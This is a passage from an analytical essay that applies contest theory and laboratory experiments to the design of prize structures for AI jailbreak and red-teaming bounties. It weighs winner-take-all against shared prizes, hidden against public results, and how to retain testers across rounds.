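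The other doubtful assumption is that prizes don't affect effort once people have entered. This may be true of a hobbyist who tests for fun, or of someone who has one method and only decides whether to submit it, but not of a professional who decides each week whether to continue. If effort does respond to prizes and skills vary widely, the prize structure that attracts a larger field also reduces the strongest testers' effort, as in Moldovanu and Sela's model.

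### Rival sponsors

Testers who skip one contest may be working on another. When sponsors compete for testers, the theory often recommends winner-take-all, even though sponsors might be expected to attract them with more prizes and less demanding competition. Azmat and Möller (2009) studied two lottery-type contests with equal funds, whose sponsors both wanted as much total effort as possible, and found that each should offer a single prize.

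Deng, Gafni and colleagues extend this result to any number of sponsors, with unequal funds and a much wider choice of rules. In their model, a sponsor receives effort worth the prize fund minus what the testers keep. More generous rules attract more testers, but the sponsor must leave each of them with as much as they could expect elsewhere. In equilibrium, the extra testers don't contribute enough effort to cover this. The result assumes that testers are equally able, indifferent to risk and have linear costs. It would be less reliable for the cautious, part-time testers who have most to gain from a guaranteed payment.

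The best number of prizes depends on the sponsor's goal. Stouras and co-authors (2020) found that sponsors who want the highest-quality submission should offer several prizes when quality depends strongly on effort, because participation then matters more, and a single prize otherwise.

*Optimal Prize Design in Parallel Rank-order Contests* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2025) finds a similar division in a model where testers have different private skills and each chooses one contest to enter. Winner-take-all is best for a sponsor who wants to maximize total effort, the greatest single effort or the combined effort of the top few, whatever other sponsors do. A sponsor who instead wants as many testers as possible above some level of skill should pay equal prizes to a number of top finishers.

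Suppose 40 testers choose between two contests, each with $10,000 in prizes, and both sponsors want testers from the top quarter by ability. If both contests offer the same prizes, about five of the ten testers in that quarter enter each one. A tester who just makes the top quarter can expect to win $55 in a contest with one prize and about $1,130 in one with seven equal prizes. If one sponsor offers seven equal prizes, the other does best by also offering seven.

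Neither sponsor ends up with more able testers than if both had offered a single prize. Everyone in this model enters one contest or the other, so prizes can only move testers between sponsors. The result helps explain how a company could win testers from a competitor, but it doesn't show that equal prizes would enlarge the small group of people able to test frontier models.

### Searching for a single flaw

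In the contests so far, someone wins whenever anyone enters. In a hunt for one flaw, the sponsor may receive nothing even if many people search, and a second prize can be claimed only if a second tester succeeds. Gersbach and colleagues built their model of "crowdsearch" for cases like this, with bug bounties among their examples. Each invited tester has a private cost of searching and decides whether to search. Those who do so each find the flaw with the same known probability, *q*, and the prize goes at random to one of the testers who found it. The tester who is only just willing to search has a cost equal to

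V × (chance that someone finds the flaw) / (expected number of searchers).

Gersbach and colleagues prove that when a sponsor has a fixed sum to divide among ranked prizes, offering it all as a single prize draws the most searchers and gives the best chance of finding the flaw. Suppose ten searchers each have a 5 per cent chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 40 per cent, but the chance that at least two do is only 9 per cent. Splitting $10,000 into two equal prizes therefore cuts the group's expected winnings from about $4,010 to about $2,440. A pool avoids this loss if everyone who finds the flaw shares the whole fund, because the sponsor then pays the full $10,000 whenever anyone succeeds.

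A sponsor that wants to save money may still prefer to offer prizes that may go unclaimed. In one of the paper's examples, scaled to a $10,000 fund, there are two possible testers, the flaw is worth $20,000 to the sponsor, and anyone who searches finds it. Each tester's search cost is equally likely to be anything up to $10,000. A single $10,000 prize gives an 89 per cent chance of success and an average gain to the sponsor of $8,889 after paying the prize. Prizes of $7,500 and $2,500 lower the chance to 84 per cent but raise the average gain to $9,600. The second prize helps here only because it makes the contest cheaper, and a single prize of about $8,570 would give the same chance of success and the same average gain.

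Inviting more testers can lower the chance that anyone finds the flaw. Each new tester makes the others less likely to win, so some of them stop searching. In another of the examples, where nearly everyone has a high cost and anyone who searches succeeds, going from two invited testers to four lowers the chance of a find from 31.1 to 29.2 per cent. The fall is small, and Gersbach and colleagues show that it doesn't happen when the flaw is hard enough to find. This effect therefore gives the developer of a well-defended model little reason to limit invitations, though there may be other reasons, such as the risk of misuse.

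Testers may miss a flaw even when the sponsor invites an unlimited number of them. If every tester has some minimum cost, only a limited number can expect to cover it from one prize. With a $10,000 prize, a minimum cost of $2,500 and a 50 per cent chance of success for each searcher, no more than about 3.2 people search on average, and they miss the flaw about 20 per cent of the time. If some people were willing to search for free, the failure rate would shrink towards zero as the crowd grew. Enthusiasts who enjoy jailbreaking are therefore valuable for their willingness to search, largely regardless of their skill.

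In their formula for a very large crowd, the best single prize rises as a flaw becomes harder to find, until no prize is worth offering. Suppose the flaw is worth $100,000 to the sponsor and the minimum cost is again $2,500. If each searcher has a 50 per cent chance of success, the best prize is about $15,800, which draws about six searchers and finds the flaw 95 per cent of the time. If the chance is 5 per cent, the best prize is about $69,300, which draws about 14 searchers, who together find the flaw only half the time. Below 2.5 per cent, any prize large enough to attract a searcher would cost the sponsor more than it could expect to gain. OpenAI raised rewards for biological jailbreaks as models improved, which fits the middle of this range, where flaws are harder to find but a prize is still worthwhile.

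An organiser can encourage people to keep searching by making sure there is a bug to find. *Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch* (2024) examines bounties in which the organiser plants a known bug alongside any real ones. Planting helps most when the organiser values real bugs highly, when real bugs are likely to exist or when the budget is low. It could also help an organiser who wants reassurance that a system is safe, because if nobody reports the planted bug, the lack of other reports is weaker evidence of safety.

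### When nobody has succeeded yet

In the crowdsearch model, testers know their chances of success, and one tester's failure reveals nothing about another's chances. Testers hunting for a universal jailbreak are less certain of their chances. If 50 skilled people have tried for a week and nobody has claimed the prize, the next person has good reason to suspect that the jailbreak doesn't exist.

*Contests for Experimentation* (Halac, Kartik and Liu, 2016; journal version 2017) studies contests in which success may be impossible. The sponsor can give the whole prize to the first tester to succeed or split it equally among everyone who succeeds by the deadline. The sponsor also chooses whether to make results public immediately or hide them until the end.

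The argument is easiest to follow with two testers and two rounds of work. Suppose the prize is $10,000 and there is a 50 per cent chance that a flaw exists. If it does, each attempt has a 50 per cent chance of finding it. Each attempt costs $900. Both testers find the first attempt worthwhile, and the question is whether a tester who has failed once will try again.

Suppose results are public and the first tester to succeed takes the whole prize. If both testers fail, each learns that the other failed too, and the chance that a flaw exists drops to 20 per cent. A second attempt by either tester would then have a 10 per cent chance of finding one. Success is worth $7,500 on average, because the other tester might succeed in the same round and split the prize. A second attempt is therefore worth $750 on average but costs $900, so both testers stop.

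Changing only one of the two rules doesn't help:

| Prize and results | Value of a second attempt after failing once | Worth $900? |
|---|---:|---|
| First to succeed takes all, results public | $750 | No |
| Equal shares, results public | $750 if the rival also failed | No |
| First to succeed takes all, results hidden | $625 | No |
| Equal shares, results hidden | $1,042 | Yes |

If results stay public, sharing the prize changes a tester's decision only after someone has succeeded, when the sponsor no longer needs more work. Hiding results without sharing the prize makes a second attempt less attractive, because the rival may already have won and left nothing to earn. If the sponsor does both, an earlier success by the rival would leave only half the prize, but it would also mean that the flaw exists. The tester can't rule out such a success, so the second attempt is worth making.

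In this example, with a $10,000 fund in both cases, the overall chance of finding a flaw rises from 37.5 per cent in the public contest to 46.9 per cent in the hidden one, out of a possible 50. If nobody finds anything, the chance that a flaw exists is 20 per cent after the public contest and 5.9 per cent after the hidden one.

Halac and colleagues go on to a continuous contest with any number of equally able testers. When results are public and the first to succeed takes all, everyone stops once the chance that a flaw exists has fallen to

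(cost of a day's work) / (daily chance of finding an existing flaw × prize).

For example, if a day's work costs $300 and has a 10 per cent chance of finding an existing flaw, testers abandon a $10,000 prize when their estimate of the chance that a flaw exists falls to 30 per cent. Adding testers doesn't change this threshold, but they all reach it sooner because failed attempts accumulate faster. A sponsor who wanted them to continue until the estimate fell to 5 per cent would have to offer $60,000.

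Whether hiding results and sharing the prize would do better depends on how a tester would respond to other people's success. If a tester would think half the prize too little to justify more work, even knowing that the flaw exists, a public winner-take-all contest is best. If an equal share would be enough even after every rival had succeeded, the sponsor should hide all results and divide the prize equally. In between, the sponsor should divide the prize equally and announce no results until a certain number of testers have succeeded. These results cover contests that never pay a later finder more than an earlier one.

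In the $300 example, with ten testers, that number is three, because a third of the prize is worth about $333 per day of work to a tester who knows the flaw exists, while a quarter is worth only $250. Cato Networks' offer of $10,000 to each of the first three successful testers is similar, except that a lone winner would receive $10,000 rather than the full $30,000.

### Public leaderboards

In a contest to find one universal jailbreak, an empty leaderboard shows testers that everyone has failed so far. If Halac and colleagues are right, this drives testers away just when the sponsor most wants them to continue. Publishing the number of attempts would make this worse, since 100,000 failures are more discouraging than 100. Hiding the leaderboard could also backfire if the first finder still takes the whole prize, because testers would worry that someone had already won. To avoid this, the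 sponsor would also have to split the prize among everyone who finds the jailbreak.

Rankings have a different effect in contests that count breaks across many models and behaviours. Testers in these contests can usually assume that more flaws exist, and a busy leaderboard may confirm it. Rankings show them how they compare with others, which affects whether they think they can win a prize. A sponsor could reduce this effect by publishing the total number of breaks without names or places. Publishing the number of people taking part probably matters less. In the parallel contests that Deng, Li and colleagues analyse, telling testers how many rivals they face makes no difference on average to who enters or how hard they work.

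The case for hiding results assumes that testers are trying related methods. If one person's failure reveals nothing about another's chances, Halac and colleagues find that a public winner-take-all contest is best again. Jailbreak hunters are probably in between, because they share many techniques, which makes one person's failure informative, but an unusual approach may work where familiar ones have failed. Testers also differ in skill, which the model leaves out. A well-known expert's failure would presumably discourage others more than a beginner's.

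Secrecy also has to hold until the deadline. A successful tester might want to announce the result to scare off rivals and keep a larger share of the prize. But if an equal share would still be worth the work, the announcement attracts more rivals by proving that the flaw exists, so the tester does better to stay quiet. Secrecy is harder for sponsors when the model is already in public use, because hiding a success for weeks may mean delaying a visible fix. A sponsor that runs the contest again also can't hide the last round's result from people deciding whether to return.

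## Theory of repeated rounds: who comes back

Testers deciding whether to return know how the last round went and have some idea of their own ability. They may have fallen behind in a running score, and some of their rivals have gained practice or prize money. The sponsor also has to decide how much prize money to keep for later rounds, since it can't offer again what it pays out now.

### What a loss tells a tester

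Losing is stronger evidence that a tester is weak when a contest has more prizes. Suppose 20 of 200 testers are strong, nobody knows who they are, and the sponsor announces only the winners. If a strong tester takes the single prize, 19 of the 199 losers are strong, so a loser's chance of being strong falls only from 10 per cent to 9.5. If the sponsor instead awards 40 prizes and strong testers win 18 of them, only 2 of the 160 losers are strong, and a loser's chance falls to just over 1 per cent. A full public ranking removes most of this difference, because testers learn their rank however many prizes there are.

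Testers can also misjudge their own ability and never correct the mistake. In *Learning and self-confidence in contests*, Krähmer studies a repeated contest among people who are unsure of their ability. Confidence makes them work harder, which makes success more likely, and success makes them more confident. In his example, there is some chance that contestants never learn how good they are and that one of them, possibly the worse one, ends up winning every time. An able tester who was unlucky in the first round could work less in the second, do badly again and take that as confirmation of low ability. A tester who leaves after the first round gets no further results that could correct the mistake.

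Winning can also mislead people. *Success, Learning, and Overconfidence in Elimination Contests* (Santos-Pinto and Sekeris, 2026) models an overconfident newcomer in a two-stage contest. An early win makes the newcomer more overconfident if they were unlikely to have high ability, and less overconfident otherwise. Overconfidence can raise the newcomer's effort in both stages. Small prizes in a beginners' round may therefore keep some weak testers working because they overestimate their chances, which benefits the sponsor more than the testers.

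### Falling behind

Drugov and Ryvkin doubt that the discouragement effect has a robust basis in one-off contests, but it has a firmer basis when early results count towards a later prize. Konrad (2010), in *Dynamic Contests*, finds the effect in races, elimination contests and repeated fights over a title. In each case, people hold back because winning the current round mostly leads to another fight that takes effort.

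Suppose two equally able testers compete for $10,000, which goes to the first to win two rounds, and each round is a lottery contest of the kind described earlier. If they win one round each, the third is an ordinary contest for $10,000, worth $2,500 to each of them after the cost of their effort. In the second round, the leader is therefore competing for $7,500, the difference between $10,000 and $2,500. The other tester is competing for only $2,500, because a win would just level the score.

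In equilibrium, the trailing tester does a quarter of the total work in the second round and wins that round a quarter of the time. They expect to gain only $156 by continuing, so they would do better to quit if taking part cost more than that. If the three rounds were separate contests for $3,333 each, each tester would expect to gain $833 per round, regardless of earlier results.

If both testers stay, the single cumulative prize still produces more work, worth about $6,400 on average against $5,000 for three separate contests, but half of it comes in the first round. If the loser of the first round is certain to quit, the total falls to $5,000, all of it in that round, and the winner collects the prize without further work. Konrad analyses a stricter version in which the hardest worker always wins a round. In that version, the trailing tester stops trying altogether.

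Prizes for individual rounds help the trailing tester. *Multi-battle contests* (Konrad and Kovenock, 2009) studies races that can have a prize for each round as well as one for overall victory. In the example above, moving $3,000 from the overall prize into round prizes of $1,000 each would raise the trailing tester's expected gain from $156 to $333.

*On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (Deng, Fu and colleagues, 2026) shows that an early lead has a lasting influence if only the number of wins counts, and not their order. Total effort then stays well below the value of the prize, however many rounds there are. Effort can come close to the full value if the winner needs a long run of consecutive wins, because one loss then undoes a lead. In a tug-of-war, where the winner must get a set number of rounds ahead, random returns to the starting position can have the same effect.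 The nearest equivalent in an AI testing contest would be a season ranking that starts again with each new model.

A sponsor that pays each round separately and keeps no running score avoids this form of discouragement. Loyalty tiers like those in OpenAI's Security Bug Bounty bring some of it back, because a newcomer earns less than a veteran for the same finding.

Losing a round can also be encouraging. *Fighting for Lemons* shows that when rivals have private information about what a shared prize is worth, a loss is partly good news because it suggests that the winner rated the prize highly. In a jailbreak hunt, a rival's success could similarly encourage the losers by showing that the target has flaws.

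The prospect of another round can reduce effort in this one. In a model Konrad describes, an owner repeatedly defends an asset against a challenger, and a challenger who can come back fights less hard each time than one who has a single chance. Testers who expect another contest next month may likewise save their free evenings, or even an unreported method, for that contest.

### Winners who pull ahead

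Some testers enter the second round with an advantage. They may have built software during the first, or spent their winnings on computing time. Clark and Nilssen (2010), in *Learning by Doing in Contests*, give a formula for what such a round is worth to each of two contestants. When the prize is V, one contestant's expected gain is

V × (rival's cost per unit of work / both contestants' costs per unit added together)².

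With equal costs and a $10,000 prize, each tester expects to gain $2,500. If the first-round winner can now work at half the cost, that tester's expected gain rises to $4,444 and the other's drops to $1,111. Total work rises by a third because the stronger tester does much more. A sponsor that measured only effort would see an improvement, even though the weaker tester would have less than half as much to gain by coming back. If both testers had halved their costs, each would still expect $2,500, and total work would be double its original level.

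The source of the advantage therefore matters. In Clark and Nilssen's 2010 model, people improve by working, whether they win or lose, so two equal contestants remain equal. In *Gaining advantage by winning contests*, Clark, Nilssen and Sand model many identical competitors, of whom only the first-round winner becomes more productive. If that advantage is below a certain size, a sponsor gets the most total effort by putting all the prize money into the second round, so that people compete in the first only for the advantage. If the advantage is larger, a single contest produces more effort. An advantage of the ideal size can raise total effort by up to a quarter over a single contest, but this assumes that the losers return for the second round.

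In a related model by Clark, Nilssen and Sand (2012), increasing the reward for an early win leads contestants who start slightly behind to work harder to catch up and those who start far behind to work less.

Möller (2012), in *Incentives versus competitive balance*, considers prizes that affect how unequal contestants are in the next contest. A larger first prize may then increase effort now but make the next contest less close. This is a reason to divide first-round money among more testers, regardless of whether they like being paid. One $10,000 prize can equip one tester with better tools, while ten $1,000 prizes can help ten testers keep up with one another.

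When contestants start out unequal, the sponsor may be able to use later rounds to make the competition more even. In *Creating Balance in Dynamic Competitions*, Clark and Nilssen (2019) find conditions under which the right number of rounds and division of prize money across them restore balance so fully that the contestants' total effort is worth as much as the entire prize fund.

### Dividing a fund over rounds

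Early prizes encourage people to practise, but money saved for later rounds pays for work done after they have become more efficient. Clark and Nilssen's 2010 model quantifies this trade-off for two contestants and two rounds. In one version, a unit of second-round work costs 1/(1 + *sa*), where *a* is the contestant's first-round effort as a share of the prize fund and *s* measures how quickly people learn.

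If *s* is 4 and the fund is $10,000, the sponsor gets the most total effort by saving about 70 per cent of the fund for the second round. Each contestant then puts in about $1,370 of effort in the first round, which cuts their cost per unit of work in the second by 35 per cent. Total effort, valued at its first-round cost, is about $8,160, compared with about $7,800 for an equal split and $5,000 if the whole fund goes into either round. The exact share therefore matters much less than paying something in both rounds.

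In all three learning curves that Clark and Nilssen try, the best share of the prize fund for the second round is at least half. It is exactly half when each extra unit of practice saves the same amount. In the version above, it reaches the whole fund once *s* exceeds about 9.7. But these contestants are certain to meet again. A tester with only a 30 per cent chance of returning has much less reason to practise for the next round, and skills learned on one AI model may be less useful on its successor.

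Some sponsors instead use early rounds to choose finalists. Konrad works through a four-person example, based on a 1986 paper by Sherwin Rosen, in which two semi-final winners meet in a final. If the only prize is $10,000 for winning the final, each finalist puts in $2,500 of effort. That effort reduces the value of a place in the final to $2,500, so each semi-finalist puts in only $625. To get equal effort in both stages from the same fund, the sponsor would have to pay $3,000 to each semi-final winner and another $4,000 to the champion. Total effort would fall from $7,500 to $6,000, but the runner-up would receive $3,000.

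### An example with invented return rates

None of these models gives the share of testers who will return, but a simple calculation can show how prize structure might affect it. Suppose 200 testers take part in the first round. Those who earn something return with probability 0.8 and the rest with probability 0.3, though both rates are invented. The sponsor can pay the whole fund to the best tester or divide it equally among the best 40.

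| Expected number of testers | One winner | Forty winners |
|---|---:|---:|
| Paid testers who return | 0.8 | 32 |
| Unpaid testers who return | 59.7 | 48 |
| **Total in round two** | **60.5** | **80** |
| Returning testers from the original top forty | 12.5 | 32 |
| Total in round three, with no newcomers | 19 | 44 |

Each extra winner adds an average of 0.5 returning testers, because payment raises a tester's chance of returning by 0.5. The whole gain comes from the forty best testers, since the other 160 are unpaid under either design. The difference also widens with time. If the sponsor pays as many winners in the second round as in the first, the forty-winner design keeps more than twice as many testers for the third round as the other design does.

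A large prize might persuade more of the losers to try again. If only one more loser in ten returned under the single-prize design, raising their return rate from 0.3 to about 0.4, both designs would keep 80 testers. But for a given number of testers, the average payout per tester is the same whether the fund goes to one person or forty. The large prize therefore gives most losers a better reason to return only if they overestimate their chances or enjoy long odds.

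Losing might also be more discouraging when forty others have won. If the other rates stayed the same, the forty-winner contest would keep its advantage until the return rate of its unpaid entrants fell to about 0.18.

Both comparisons assume that payment causes people to return. If the forty best testers are keener and would return with probability 0.8 whether or not they earned anything, a contest with one winner would also be left with 80 testers. Records showing that paid testers return more often therefore aren't enough to establish that payment causes them to return.

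### When recruitment matters more

A sponsor can recruit newcomers to replace the testers who don't return. To get back to 200 testers in the second round, it needs an average of 139.5 newcomers after a contest with one winner and 120 after a contest with forty winners. A large headline prize therefore makes up for the additional testers lost if it attracts at least 20 more newcomers than the same money divided into small prizes.

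The number of newcomers needed to make up the loss in skill depends on how good they are. If a returning tester finds twice as much as a newcomer, the large prize has to attract 39 extra people to replace the 19.5 it failed to keep. A sponsor looking for a universal jailbreak may care only about testers as good as the original top forty. If one newcomer in five is that good, as in the first round, replacing 19.5 of them takes about 98 extra newcomers. Recruitment therefore matters more than retention when newcomers are plentiful and experience counts for little, for instance because old methods don't work on the new model.

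### The missing model

There seems to be no model of repeated rounds in which people choose each time whether to enter and the sponsor chooses how to split the prizes. Ghosh and Kleinberg model both entry and the prize split, and so do Azmat and Möller in *Competition amongst Contests*, but both models cover only one round. Clark and Nilssen's 2010 model has two rounds, but neither contestant can leave.

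The closest model may be in *Temporary exclusion in repeated contests* (Azrieli, 2024), which notes that economists have done much less work on repeated contests. In the model, a large population of people decide in each period whether to apply for an award, as researchers do with grants. People apply if their chance of success is at least C/(C + V), where V is the benefit of winning and C is the loss from rejection. If the benefit is $900 and the loss is $100, they apply when their chance is at least 10 per cent.

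Azrieli models what happens if rejected applicants have to sit out the next round. When the benefit of winning is large enough, people with weak applications stop applying, which could help a sponsor that receives too many poor reports. Very long bans backfire because so few people remain eligible that almost all of them apply and win. The model fixes the value and number of awards and redraws each person's quality at random every period. It doesn't include people learning their ability, improving with practice or giving up after a run of losses.

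Until someone builds the missing model, the effect of the prize split on retention has to be measured, starting with how much being paid changes a tester's chance of returning. The size of the payment also matters. If the fund is $10,000, the forty winners in the example get $250 each, which may leave their return rate well below 0.8. A rate above about 0.31 would still retain more testers than the single-prize design, provided that the hope of winning the large prize did not make losers more likely to return.

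Testers who come close to a prize may respond differently from those who finish far behind. After a near miss, they might expect to win next time or decide that the effort isn't worth repeating. With one prize, these testers include the second- and third-best in the field, whom the sponsor most needs to keep, while with forty prizes they are the people who finished just below fortieth place.

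## Laboratory experiments on prize splits

In a laboratory experiment, the experimenter randomly assigns each person a prize split. If one split produces more effort, the reason can't be that it attracted keener people. The drawback is that the subjects are usually students who spend about an hour playing for small sums.

Experimenters measure effort in two ways. Some give subjects play money, which the subjects can later exchange for cash, and let them spend part of it on their chance of a prize. Their spending can then be compared with an exact prediction. Others set a real task, such as solving mazes. A real task brings in differences in skill, but experimenters can't tell how burdensome each extra minute of work is for the subject.

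### One prize or two

Sheremeta (2009), in *Essays on Experimental Investigation of Lottery Contests*, recruited 132 students to compete in groups of four. Each had 60 francs of play money to spend per round, and the prize fund was 120 francs, worth $2.40. A subject's chance of winning equalled their share of the group's spending, as in the lottery contest described earlier. If there was a second prize, the computer drew again among the other three. Most subjects played 30 rounds under one set of prizes and 30 under another, with a new random group each time.

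| Prizes in francs | Predicted total spending | Actual total spending | Average gain per subject |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 120 | 90 | 120.1 | 0.0 |
| 90 and 30 | 80 | 117.4 | 0.7 |
| 60 and 60 | 70 | 86.4 | 8.4 |

The splits ranked as the theory predicts, with the single prize drawing the most spending and the equal prizes far less. But moving 30 francs from the top prize to a runner-up hardly reduced spending. The difference between the top two rows was statistically significant only in the last 15 rounds.

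Individual spending also differed between those two rows in ways the averages don't show. Under the single prize, more subjects spent nothing and more spent all 60 francs, although everyone had the same chance of winning per franc. A sponsor who looked only at the average would not see that more people had stayed out.

Sheremeta also divided the four subjects into two pairs, each competing for its own 60-franc prize. Total spending was 78.6 francs, compared with 86.4 when all four competed for the same two prizes. An organiser who put testers into separate divisions might also lose some effort. Divisions can make competition fairer, but that couldn't help here because the subjects were already equal.

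*Designing Sales Contests* reports the opposite result. In its two laboratory experiments, contests worked better with more than one winner, and making the winners' prizes unequal brought no further improvement. The disagreement is not very surprising, because in experiments with play money the experimenter chooses how luck works and how fast costs rise, and the best split depends on both. These experiments can show whether people respond to a given set of incentives roughly as predicted, but not which set of incentives a jailbreak contest resembles.

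### When weaker contestants give up

Moldovanu and Sela's theory predicts that contestants' effort rises smoothly with ability. Müller and Schotter (2010), in *Workaholics and Dropouts in Organizations*, tested the theory's predictions about prizes and found that they fitted average behaviour well but not individual behaviour. Low-ability subjects made little or no effort, while high-ability subjects worked harder than was in their interest.

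Designing a contest around the theory's averages is therefore risky. In the three-tester example, the weakest testers do very little under a single prize, so the sponsor loses little if they stop. The sponsor loses more if testers of middling ability also stop. Overwork could be a problem too, since a strong tester who puts more effort into a contest than it is worth has a reason to skip the next one.

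Whether weak contestants give up seems to depend on whether they know they are weak. Freeman and Gelber, in *Prize Structure and Information in Tournaments*, had 468 people solve paper mazes in groups of six. Everyone first worked for 15 minutes at 20 cents per maze. The experimenters then told half of the groups how many mazes each member had solved, and every group spent another 15 minutes competing for a $30 fund. Some groups split the fund equally regardless of score, some gave it all to the top scorer, and some paid the top five $15, $7, $5, $2 and $1.

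| Prizes in the second round | Mazes solved, rivals' scores unknown | Mazes solved, rivals' scores known |
|---|---:|---:|
| $5 for everyone | 12.9 | 15.6 |
| $30 for the top scorer | 16.5 | 16.1 |
| Ladder from $15 to $1 | 16.4 | 18.6 |

Subjects scored equally well under the ladder and the single prize when they didn't know their rivals' scores, but about 2.5 mazes higher under the ladder when they did. Adjusting for first-round scores reduces the gap to 1.8 mazes, and a gap at least that large would appear about one time in ten even if the two splits were equally good.

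The difference between strong and weak subjects is clearer. Among subjects who knew the scores, those in the bottom half of their group improved by about 4.3 mazes more under the ladder than under the single prize. Those in the top half did about equally well under both. The ladder also produced slightly better top scores, which matters to a sponsor who wants only the best finding. These results go against the models in which a second prize makes the strongest contestants work less.

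The first column of the table is a rough guide to a contest's opening round, and the second column is a rough guide to later rounds, when testers have seen a leaderboard. On this evidence, a sponsor could use either split in the first round but has more reason to use a ladder afterwards. However, the subjects took part in only one tournament, so Freeman and Gelber did not observe how anyone behaved after losing one.

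Subjects solved the mazes on paper, so they could also claim more than they had solved. When rivals' scores were known, they overclaimed by an average of 0.51 mazes under the ladder of prizes, 0.46 under the single prize and 0.18 under equal pay. Prizes of any kind increased false claims. A sponsor who gives prizes for more places may therefore have more doubtful reports to check, especially if the rules for a valid break are ambiguous.

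### Choosing whether to enter

In the experiments described so far, everyone had to take part. Cason, Masters and Sheremeta (2010), in *Entry into Winner-Take-All and Proportional-Prize Contests*, instead let subjects choose between entering a contest and receiving a guaranteed payment for each piece of work. This is the closest laboratory test of whether a winner-take-all prize or a shared pool attracts more testers.

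Subjects added up sets of five two-digit numbers by hand for five minutes. They first did this for 40 cents per correct answer, which gave the experimenters a measure of skill. Later, 69 students each had six chances to enter a contest with three rivals. In three of the contests, the best of the four would win $20, and in the other three, the four would share $20 in proportion to their correct answers. Anyone who stayed out did the same task at the 40-cent rate.

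The rivals' scores came from 24 students in earlier sessions who had been required to compete. Before deciding whether to compete, each subject saw how many sums their rivals had solved at the 40-cent rate. The experimenters chose the rivals so that the subject sometimes faced a weaker group, sometimes a stronger group and sometimes a group with one outstanding performer.

A subject who expected to solve 12 sums could count on $4.80 by staying out. For that person, the winner-take-all contest was worth entering only if it offered at least a 24 per cent chance of winning. The pool paid more per answer than the 40 cents for staying out if the four contestants solved fewer than 50 sums between them. One very strong rival could ruin a subject's chance of winning the single prize, but could only somewhat reduce their share of the pool.

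| Rivals | Entered winner-take-all | Entered the shared pool |
|---|---:|---:|
| Weaker group | 91% | 93% |
| Stronger group | 25% | 43% |
| Group with one outstanding performer | 7% | 51% |
| **All groups** | **41%** | **62%** |

Sharing the prize money drew in people who expected to lose. Entry rose significantly among subjects who had scored below their group's average and among those with the lowest score in the group. Cason and colleagues found no significant difference among those with the highest score, most of whom entered both contests, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a moderate fall in their entry when the money was shared.

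Entrants to the pool solved 1,509 sums, 40 per cent more than the 1,077 solved in the winner-take-all contests. They averaged 11.7 each, compared with 12.7 under winner-take-all, because the pool's entrants were weaker on average. Individual subjects did about equally well in both contests, and the 24 students who had to compete averaged 13.6 sums with the pool and 13.4 under winner-take-all.

However, sharing produced hardly any extra work overall. People solved 2,580 sums when the pool was on offer and 2,517 when the single prize was, including those solved at the guaranteed 40-cent rate. The pool mostly moved work from the guaranteed rate into the contest. That would help a sponsor competing with other sponsors, but it doesn't show that sharing increases the total amount of testing.

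The guaranteed rate also affected who stayed out. People who declined the pool averaged 13.7 sums at 40 cents each, two more than those who entered it. Under winner-take-all, entrants did better than those who declined. Once Cason and colleagues accounted for the rivals' scores, a higher score made subjects more likely to enter the winner-take-all contest but made no difference to whether they entered the pool. A pool can therefore increase participation without attracting especially skilled entrants.

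### Recorded rivals and mistaken entry

Subjects competed against recorded rivals, so no subject's decision affected anyone else's chances, which makes the results easier to interpret. In an open contest, people who expected to lose under winner-take-all would stay away, and those who entered would face rivals stronger than the average student. A shared prize pool that attracted more people would pay each of them less. Neither effect could appear in the experiment because it always had four contestants.

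The published earnings imply that people who entered the winner-take-all contest won nearly half the time against three rivals. They could pick the groups they expected to beat, and the recorded students couldn't withdraw. As a result, the experimenters paid about 72 cents per correct answer under winner-take-all, compared with 43 cents under the pool. A real sponsor with a fixed $20 prize would not face that difference.

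Some of the extra entry was probably a mistake. Cason and colleagues estimated each subject's expected payoff from entering, given the known scores. Subjects made the better choice 86 per cent of the time with the single prize but 69 per cent with the pool. Across both contests, 36 per cent of entries were mistaken, compared with 8.5 per cent of decisions to stay out.

One student, for example, solved 14 sums at the guaranteed rate, while his rivals solved 13, 15 and 21. In the next period he solved 20, which would have earned him $8 at the guaranteed rate. But his rivals improved to 20, 20 and 23 in their contests, so his share of the pool would have been about $4.80. A newcomer to a testing contest could make the same error by looking at last season's scores and expecting to improve while rivals do not.

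If people learn from such errors, sharing may lose some of its advantage in later rounds. Entry declined slightly over the session, but each subject had only three chances to enter each contest, too few to show where entry would settle.

Sharing the prize did not remove the gap in entry between men and women. Men entered 56 per cent of the contests and women 45 per cent, but the difference was statistically significant only for the pool, the less risky of the two contest types. When the pool was the better choice, men entered 87 per cent of the time and women 70 per cent. Differences in risk aversion did not explain the gap, so removing risk from the prizes may not be enough to attract everyone who would do well.

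### Does sharing reduce effort?

Subjects had five minutes for the addition task and nothing else to do, so their near-identical scores may only mean that everyone worked as fast as they could. That resembles Ghosh and Kleinberg's model, in which people decide whether to enter and then do their best. A tester who can stop at any time also decides how long to work.

Cason, Masters and Sheremeta (2020), in *Winner-take-all and proportional-prize contests*, made effort costly. They put 144 students in pairs, with a new partner in each round, and gave each student 100 francs of play money. Each student chose an effort level from 0 to 100, at a cost that rose with the square of effort. Performance was effort multiplied by a random number that represented luck. Students played 20 rounds of each of three contests, all with a prize of 100 francs. In one, the better performer won the whole prize.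 In another, a lottery awarded the whole prize, and each student's chance of winning was proportional to their performance. In the last, the two split the prize in proportion to performance.

| Contest | Small luck: predicted effort | Small luck: actual effort | Large luck: predicted effort | Large luck: actual effort |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Better performer wins | 70.7 | 62.4 | 50.0 | 51.2 |
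| Lottery for one prize | 34.6 | 51.3 | 31.1 | 46.1 |
| Shared prize | 34.6 | 45.2 | 31.1 | 42.4 |

When effort had a cost, sharing the prize did reduce effort. Students chose 28 per cent less effort with a shared prize than with a winner-take-all prize when luck played a small part, and 17 per cent less when it played a large part. Sponsors therefore lose less effort by sharing the prize when luck matters more, because luck weakens the incentive created by a single prize.

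The difference between sharing and the lottery is harder to explain. The theory predicts equal effort from people who care only about average winnings, but students worked 8 to 12 per cent less when they shared the prize. Risk aversion would have the opposite effect, since it makes the lottery less attractive. People seem to put some value on winning the whole prize, apart from the money.

Together, the experiments suggest that a sponsor must weigh more entrants against less work from each. If sharing reduces effort per entrant by 28 per cent, the worst case in these experiments, the number of entrants has to rise by 38 per cent to keep total effort the same. Entry rose by 52 per cent in the 2010 experiment, which would be enough. This comparison is rough because the two experiments used different tasks and the additional entrants in 2010 were less skilled.

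### Why subjects spend too much

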